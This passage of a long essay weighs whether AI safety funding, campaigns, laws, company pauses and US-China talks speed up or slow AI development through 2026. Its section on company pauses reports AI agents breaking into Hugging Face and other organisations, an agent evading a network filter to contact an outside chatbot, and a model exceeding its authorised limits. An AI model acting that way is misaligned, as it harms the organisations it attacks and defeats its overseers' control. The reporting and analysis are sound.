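Worry about AI has probably sped up AI development more by helping to create AI companies than by producing any alignment paper. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, said in 2011 that AI was his top candidate for the greatest risk of the century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Ilya Sutskever also left OpenAI and started a safety-focused company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024.

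People worried about AI also helped fund the labs developing it. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and has funded AI safety for years, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017.

Some of these people directly advanced capabilities. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and others at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. This gave companies a reason to spend much more on large models. A few months later, Tom Brown was lead author on the GPT-3 paper. All four later co-founded Anthropic.

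The founders argue that others would have built advanced AI anyway, with less concern for safety. Some evidence supports this. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training transformers to predict text had nothing to do with alignment. Google also had far more money than any of the new companies.

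But Google was slow to release its chatbots until ChatGPT appeared. Without OpenAI, Google might have stayed cautious for another year or two, and without Anthropic, the other companies would have had one fewer competitor. Nobody can calculate how much the two companies together sped up AI development, but it could easily be by more than the five months in the break-even calculation. If so, hiring 20 per cent more alignment researchers wouldn't make up for the lost time, though the companies' influence on safety rules and research might.

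This history is a stronger reason to be careful about funding AI companies than to avoid independent alignment research, because a university group that studies deception doesn't become a competitor of Google.

### Research least likely to speed up AI

If a company is reluctant to pay for research because it can't sell the result, that research is less likely to speed up AI and more likely to need a subsidy. Several kinds of alignment work fit this description fairly well.

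- Tests for hidden goals can give a company or regulator a reason to delay a system.
- Model organisms are usually too small to be commercially interesting.
- Methods for removing knowledge of how to make weapons reduce one dangerous ability and leave most useful ones alone.
- Research on containment asks how to stop a misaligned system from doing damage, for instance by monitoring its actions and limiting its access to computers.
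- Mathematical theory about future systems has little to offer a company that wants to release a product next month.

None of these is entirely safe. A difficult test can give developers a target to train for, and better containment may make a company willing to use a system it would otherwise have kept switched off. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that realistic model organisms also advance capabilities. A model that closely resembles a future system plotting against its makers would need some of the abilities that make such a system dangerous.

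Christiano warned against an alignment field that avoids any problem whose solution might improve a product, because its members would never learn how to make their ideas work. Developers also probably wouldn't use a method that made a model much worse. Christiano thinks researchers should have to explain which serious failure their work addresses. The projects he favoured in 2023 included preventing very rare failures and finding cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

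Tests for hidden goals are probably the best choice on these criteria. They address the failure that people who fear catastrophe worry about most, and companies have less reason to fund tests that might expose problems in their models than research that improves their products. The tests can also make delay more likely, which almost no other alignment research does. A funder could reduce the remaining risk by having independent researchers keep some of the test questions secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.

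## Whether opposition can slow AI development

A safety test can justify delaying an AI system, but somebody still has to impose the delay. Campaigners made their first large-scale call for a delay in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

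No major developer paused. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later said did better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Italy's data protection authority had more effect that spring than the letter, which OpenAI could ignore. The authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI had to comply. It withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. The order interrupted one product in one country and did not slow the training of new models.

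### Laws that can delay a model

Legislators have passed many AI laws since 2023, but few of them let anyone hold back a dangerous model.

| Law | Main requirement | Power to delay a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | None directly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | None directly |
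| Illinois's 2025 ban on AI therapy | Companies may not offer therapy by chatbot | None, since it covers a single use |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models assess and reduce serious risks | Regulators can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

The California and New York legislatures both passed stronger bills, which would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024. New York's governor negotiated the removal of the ban, and the resulting law takes effect in January 2027. Campaigners therefore won transparency requirements, which may give a future regulator better evidence, but no legal power to block a release.

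In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on the largest AI models. A developer could respond by releasing a model everywhere except Europe, so the law is more likely to delay European customers' access to AI than to slow its development. But losing such a large market would be expensive, which gives developers a reason to comply.

A government may not need a new law to hold a model back. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 and had lifted the restrictions by 6 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The executive order President Trump signed that June was much weaker. It created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

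Lawsuits might also slow AI development. By late November, AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. A large award could make developers more careful, but courts usually act after the harm is done, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### What voters did in November 2026

The US midterm elections were the first big electoral test of opposition to AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that voters backed restrictions on data centres or rejected projects in 44 of the 45 local votes with complete counts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Trackers' totals differ slightly because they include different measures and some results came in late.

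Some of the measures only advised officials to act, while others required voters to approve each project. One in Kansas placed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). More votes were due in Arkansas and North Dakota in December.

In ballots on data centres, about 77 per cent of voters favoured restrictions. But the total was only 265,967 votes, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. Places that hold such ballots may also be more worried about data centres than the rest of the country. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. Across the country, 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial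 or major factor in how they voted for Congress, though Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people cited corruption and the cost of living.

Candidates who opposed data centres also did well. Slade and colleagues, who work for an advocacy group, counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress and six winning candidates for governor who supported moratoriums. One was Gina Hinojosa in Texas. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030.

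Tomorrow Together, a political committee that wants to regulate AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) says the committee set out to defeat an opponent in each race. Democrats won by a landslide, which weakens the evidence that the committee's spending affected the results. If each opponent already had an 80 per cent chance of losing, all six would have lost 26 per cent of the time without that spending.

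### What the industry's money bought

The industry's main committee, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation to replace state laws. It copied a method that worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the committee's advertisements would cover subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant not mentioning AI.

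NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the industry group Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, while its main rival, Public First, spent more than $63 million by its own count and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The industry's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats and no record on AI. Some may not support its positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

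The AI industry's best-known electoral victory still went to a candidate who supported regulation. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores narrowly lost to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). An ally of Bores told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous.

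The contest also cost the committee money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after employees objected, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

The industry's attempt to frighten politicians failed here, but people who want AI development to stop did not win either. Supporters of stricter rules may still want to build superintelligence, and Anthropic, which had pledged $20 million to Public First, trains some of the most advanced models in the world.

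### Why votes on data centres may not slow dangerous AI

Local restrictions have delayed little construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects. Those projects total 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027.

Better algorithms could make up for a delay of that size. Suppose that the lost 2.3 gigawatts cut developers' computing power by 6 per cent, and that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the estimate that Carlsmith cites. The time developers need to recover is then

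8 months × log₂(1 ÷ 0.94) = 0.7 months

or about three weeks. The calculation is crude because some experiments need large numbers of chips however good the algorithms are. Even so, restrictions would have to block far more construction to delay dangerous AI by a year.

Companies can also build elsewhere. Analysts expect some projects to move to other states, and the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) mentions a $15 billion expansion that Google announced in Malaysia. Developers facing delays at their largest sites are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, which attract less attention.

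Most voters decided for local reasons. In Ohio, which held 21 of the votes, people in cities, suburbs and farming areas worried about electricity bills and grid reliability, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power plant, but that would not reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

State governments could have more effect than towns. A moratorium across Texas would affect far more capacity than the 300 local bans have. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares also fell within days of the election because investors feared slower construction. If that fear made it harder for developers to borrow, opposition could slow them even where they found somewhere to build. But nobody yet knows whether the fall in share prices will change what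 companies spend.

### Bills to stop or pause AI in Congress

Two federal bills would go much further than local bans. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. A senator introduced it on 25 March 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. By June, Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no further action.

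Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the other bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to release an advanced model. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to exist. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders' office adds that the United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

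Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban AI systems from building other AI systems, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). That provision would affect developers immediately, because they already use AI for much of their research. A ban on superintelligence alone might not affect them until they were close to building it, and they could dispute whether a system met the definition.

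The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses then, so the sponsors of both bills would have to reintroduce them.

The next Congress will be friendlier to AI legislation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

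Public opinion is not the main obstacle to slowing AI development. Wiblin cites polls in which 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly, and four in five want safety rules even if these slow development. But Democrats disagree about what to do. Irwin and colleagues describe progressives who want moratoriums, business-friendly members who prefer pacing, and others who would start with routine disclosure rules.

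Congress could also attach AI measures to laws that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. These measures might fund a stronger regulator, but Wiblin doubts that such workarounds would slow the race enough.

### The company pauses of 2026

Developers paused some work in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table is based on their announcements and on reports by Axios and the Press Trust of India.

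| Company | What went wrong | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The same attack, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
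| OpenAI | In September, an agent evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models, apart from some exceptions | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

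Incidents were the main cause of these pauses. Campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023 without success, but the companies acted within weeks of discovering that their own systems had got out of control. They restarted when they thought they had fixed the immediate problem. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

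Alignment funding still helped the case for restraint here, because it supported safety researchers who could recognise the problem and explain it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research both investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Their reports gave politicians and the public an account that didn't rely on OpenAI's word.

Incidents have also led legislators to introduce bills. Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, two members of Congress from opposing parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Sanders's office also cited the summer's incidents as the reason for his bill, according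 to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Wiblin thinks the attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September as a deliberate protest and warned that AI could kill everyone, so campaigners must have some influence. Wiblin expects another shocking incident to make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act, and he wants people to draft good laws before it happens. If he is right, a campaign with no immediate effect may still determine what a frightened government does later. This is plausible, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since a campaigner can always say that the right incident has not happened yet.

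### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

AI companies' leaders and staff have also asked for a slowdown. Anthropic proposed a collective one in June 2026, and employees of AI companies supported the idea in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators working inside AI companies
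- coordination between companies on the speed of progress
- cooperation between governments around the world

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators may find a reason to slow down, but their presence does not by itself slow development. The other two steps depend on others agreeing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

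Anthropic had already weakened its own policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Carlsmith, who works there, calls the remaining option "burning a lead", which means that a developer ahead of its rivals uses its advantage to spend more time on safety. That time runs out when the rivals catch up, so a company with a two-month lead gets at most two extra months.

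Automating AI research could put a company that pauses even further behind. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor's AI systems did research three times as fast as its staff do now, that competitor would gain about three months. Rodriguez argues that this is why companies will not slow down enough without rules that bind all of them.

The federal government has not set such rules. Trump told the United Nations in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The following day, the heads of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down. A week later, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, and he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and does not limit development.

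Meanwhile AI development has sped up. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities on clearly defined tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the estimate is right, the acceleration would quickly cancel out the pauses, which covered only a few weeks of work at two companies.

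### The race between two countries

Fear of China is one of the main arguments against slowing down in the United States. Carlsmith uses an example to show why two countries might still hold back. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first. The chance is 60 per cent if your rival gets there first, because you think it is less careful. If neither rushes, the chance eventually falls to 10 per cent.

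Your decision also depends on how much you value the world that follows. Call a surviving world led by your country 100, and extinction 0. If your rival holds back and you rush, you can expect 50 per cent of 100, or 50. If you hold back too, you have a 90 per cent chance of living in a world that neither country dominates. Holding back is better if

0.9 × value of the shared world > 50

The shared world therefore has to be worth more than about 56, so you could strongly prefer to lead the world and still decide not to rush.

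The next table uses invented numbers for the other values. The shared world is worth 80 and a world led by your rival is worth 40. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 33 | 50 |
| You hold back | 16 | 72 |

As in Grace's game, a country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. If both countries see the situation this way, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the other will turn up.

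Trust matters even when both countries want restraint. With these numbers, holding back is better only if you think your rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections can raise your confidence above that level. More competitors make the problem harder. If ten countries or companies could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did would be only 35 per cent.

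Restraint also has to make AI safer. If it reduced the risk of extinction only to 40 per cent, holding back together would be worth 48 to each country, while rushing alone would still be worth 50. Each country would then have a reason to rush whatever the other did. Alignment research during a halt could therefore help keep the halt stable by giving both countries something to gain from waiting.

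Carlsmith warns that a government that does not believe in the danger might not want a deal, and the same arithmetic shows why. Suppose it thinks the risk is 5 per cent if anyone rushes and 1 per cent if nobody does. Rushing alone is then worth 95 to it, and mutual restraint only 79. If it also thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the race, it values racing at 89 and would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement. Trump's public statements fit this description fairly well. Evidence that convinced such a government of the danger would be more useful than a better-designed treaty.

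The United States gains less of a lead by rushing if the Chinese government can copy whatever American companies build, and Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American models. Better security would protect that lead, but it would also make racing more attractive.

### Enforcement through computing hardware

An agreement to slow AI development is of little use if a country can break it in secret. Cheating is harder because training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is.

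Inspectors could also check electricity use. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as 800,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment, and the local power company knows how much it consumes. Inspectors could compare the data centre's power supply with what its registered chips need and ask about any difference.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are used for, since the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Finding out requires access to records or monitoring equipment, which countries are likely to resist for fear of spying. Carlsmith mentions a cruder possibility, in which countries deliberately build data centres that are vulnerable to attack, so that if cooperation broke down, each could stop the other without trusting an inspector.

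A limit on computing power also gets weaker as algorithms improve. Rodriguez compares it to a limit on fuel, which engineers can get around by building a more efficient engine. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and was reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a government would have to lower its limit by about 65 per cent a year to keep capabilities constant. A fixed limit would slow developers down but would not stop them.

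Small data centres create another gap in hardware controls. Forty 25-megawatt sites draw as much power as a one-gigawatt site and are harder to find. Training a single model across all of them is slower and less efficient, but a government determined to cheat might accept that. Hardware controls are therefore better at catching a very large project quickly than at preventing a small one from ever succeeding.

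The United States can already slow AI development in China to some extent. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and 80,000 Hours argues that it could close off most of China's remaining access under existing law. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support tighter export controls and action against smuggling, which he thinks would strengthen America's position if it ever wanted a treaty. But the controls could also work against what opponents of AI want, because they slow China without slowing American companies and give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would be much harder for the United States to control.

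### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have started to talk about AI safety. Their leaders discussed it at a meeting in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. On 25 September, three days after Trump rejected international regulation at the United Nations, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. The next exchange was due by November.

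These steps fall far short of mutual restraint. The September announcement included no limit on training, no register of chips and no inspections. An incident channel could still keep Beijing from mistaking a runaway AI system's attack on a Chinese power grid for an American one. Regular meetings could also help each government judge whether the other takes the danger seriously, and in a stag hunt each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Such talks can lead to limits quickly once both sides want them. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than two months after agreeing to set up a hotline, although they had been negotiating the ban for years.

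## Whether opposing developers harms alignment work inside them

Without a treaty, campaigners direct much of their pressure at AI companies, which also employ many of the world's alignment researchers. A campaign could therefore damage the alignment work that would make AI safer if the campaign failed.

### Alexander's argument of 2022

In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined safety advocates shaming AI companies the way climate activists shame oil companies. He thought this would mostly hurt the companies most responsive to shaming, then DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their staff quit, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook. He asked whether readers would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

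He made up the dates, and he admitted that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060. The length of the delay matters a lot. Suppose alignment research reduces the danger of building superintelligence by a tenth each year. Four extra years would reduce it by 34 per cent, so the delay is worthwhile unless Facebook would be more than 1.5 times as dangerous as OpenAI with the same knowledge. Thirty extra years would reduce it by 96 per cent, so Facebook would have to be about 24 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit.

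Alexander also described an informal alliance between the companies and alignment researchers. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them the latest models and listened to proposals, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. The companies might stop doing this if safety advocates openly opposed them. Opposition could also hurt recruitment, because most future alignment researchers were students, academics or open-source programmers who liked AI research, and they might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the argument for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

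Grace's essay later that year treated caution as a way of cooperating with AI researchers. They would die in a catastrophe too, and many of them already thought one was possible, so asking them to slow down need not be an attack. This is a good answer to the worry about goodwill but a weaker one to the worry about careless rivals, because in Grace's simple game a player whose rival is certain to build usually does better by building too.

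Events since 2022 are a poor test of Alexander's prediction, because campaigners have become much more hostile but have hardly slowed OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies are still among the leading developers.

### "Against SURA" and the two plans

Alexander returned to the subject in "Against SURA" in October 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi quotes his definition, which has three parts:

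- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its rivals.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries carry on.

Alexander compares this with two kinds of plan. Plan A means working for a negotiated global pause. The name comes from a scenario that Alexander helped write and that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his AI Futures Project published in July. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario's central element is a joint system of AI regulation with China.

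Plan C covers everything else and mainly means making the best of a continuing race. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, opposes the plan and summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026).

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
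3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander hopes that ordinary alignment methods will work long enough for AI systems to take over the research. He thinks Plan A is better but will probably fail, which leaves much of humanity's chance of survival depending on Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to check that countries keep an agreement, whereas Plan C needs companies full of people who worry about alignment. If those people quit and their companies stop, less careful companies will build superintelligence. Alexander thinks SURA would sacrifice Plan C for a slightly better chance of Plan A, and might even make Plan A less likely.

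He still supports a global pause. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply to Vitalik, in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

The trade-off depends heavily on how well Plan C would work. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving if it did. A campaign raises the chance of a pause to 11 per cent but makes Plan C less likely to succeed. The table shows how far Plan C's chance of success would have to fall to cancel the campaign's benefit.

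| Chance of survival under Plan C | Fall in that chance that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06 points |
| 75% | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 1 point |

Alexander is near the top of this table. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, he puts the overall risk of doom at 25 per cent and says that a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Someone who gives Plan C a 10 per cent chance of working can accept about 17 times as much damage to it as someone who gives it 90 per cent.

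### Zvi's reply

Zvi accepts much of this. He says Alexander's strongest point is the one about relying on Plan C, and agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans. He also agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it.

But an individual decides only whether to add a little more pressure. Zvi thinks most of the disputed actions help both plans, though by different amounts, and he expects reasonable campaigning to help even Plan C on balance. A public resignation, for example, can alarm politicians and make managers spend more on safety to keep their remaining staff. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that outside criticism works partly because companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys".

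Zvi also disagrees with Alexander about alignment itself. He rejects the idea that models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people. He considers Plan C possible but sees several ways for it to fail, even if its methods are sound. For example, the companies might carry out the methods badly, or people might solve alignment and then use the aligned systems in ways that end in disaster.

Zvi also argues on moral grounds that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He doesn't believe that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but he thinks anyone who does should count this work among them. He accepts that a person might weigh the harms and benefits and decide to carry on, as long as they don't pretend the work is innocent. Alexander had compared people who do this work to people who pay to use advanced AI. The comparison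 appalled Zvi, because a subscription adds very little to the race compared with a researcher's full-time work.

He sees the claim that someone else would do the work anyway as an excuse. It is also partly a factual claim, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* gives a reason to doubt it. Alexander describes good AI researchers there as nearly irreplaceable and worth tens of millions of dollars each. If so, a capability researcher who quits slows the company down, but a good alignment researcher may be just as hard to replace.

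The two sides also use different comparisons. In his reply to Vitalik, Alexander says he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil. Pace instead imagines Mexico's drug cartels preparing to overthrow the government, while a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. The government would have to stop both groups.

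Pace's comparison is better if the careful company's own system could cause the catastrophe, or if its progress speeds up everyone else. Alexander's is better if the careless companies are close behind and would soon build the same thing whatever the careful one did. Vitalik adds that Plan C is much the same in practice as openly trying to dominate the world with AI, since in both cases people who believe they are the good guys race ahead. A foreign government has little reason to trust Plan C, so pursuing it could also make Plan A harder to achieve.

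### Irving's limited pause

Zvi denies that SURA is the consensus among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good and provide much of the money for AI safety. He thinks even a weak version is a minority view and the full version is rare. Geoffrey Irving, who led the team that first applied human feedback to language models at OpenAI, makes a similar complaint in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He says Alexander attacks an extreme version of a unilateral pause and admits that it is extreme only deep in his post.

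In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. It might halt only its largest training runs, or small experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and can adapt the definition as others join. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody else pauses, it starts training again.

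This avoids much of the damage Alexander fears, because alignment researchers keep their jobs and their access to models. A company with a six-month lead that paused for two months would still be four months ahead if its rivals didn't speed up. The companies that halted some of their work in the summer of 2026 kept competing.

Irving also questions whether companies would find it easier to promise to stop if others do. A company that made this promise would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. His own plan has a similar difficulty, since the company must decide when its example has failed. It could also choose a definition that requires it to give up almost nothing. Even so, the plan shows that a company can stop alone without destroying its safety work, so Alexander's objection is much stronger against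 mass resignations than against a short, limited pause.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

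Jacob Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had no stake in the company's success. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried that a closer race would encourage shortcuts.

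International Business Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Evidently, he could say this publicly without first quitting his job.

Politicians and company leaders responded within days. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes how Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk and Amodei published his call to slow down. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with Amodei. This is good evidence for Zvi's claim that public resignations raise awareness, although Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, namely the attack on Hugging Face and the prospect of self-improving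 AI.

Most resignations have much less effect. Noahpinion lists several people who had resigned over similar fears, including Geoffrey Hinton at Google in 2023, Kokotajlo at OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic earlier in 2026. Coxon quit after the Hugging Face attack had frightened people. Others who resign after him cannot count on the same attention, and each further resignation is likely to be less newsworthy.

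When Coxon left, Anthropic lost a capability researcher but no alignment research. The effect of quitting depends on the researcher's job. Suppose progress in capability research and in alignment research each grows with the square root of the number of people working on it.

| Who quits, across the whole industry | Alignment progress before dangerous AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 5% of capability researchers | Up 2.6% |
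| 5% of alignment researchers | Down 2.5% |
| 5% of both | No change |

The gain in the first row exists only if people quit across the whole industry. If they all leave one careful company, its rivals may still build dangerous AI just as soon, and the careful company will have less influence over how they do it. This part of Alexander's argument applies best to resignations. Quitting does less harm if an alignment researcher then joins an independent group, but they may lose access to the newest models. SURA's demand that alignment staff quit too is therefore the hardest part of it to defend, unless their resignations attract a lot of attention. Herd and cousin_it likewise wanted a larger share of capability staff than of alignment staff to resign publicly.

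### Dismissals and gagging clauses

In a 2022 essay, Alexander predicted that safety researchers would lose their place in AI companies if outsiders were hostile to those companies. The best-documented conflicts, however, have been between the companies and their own staff.

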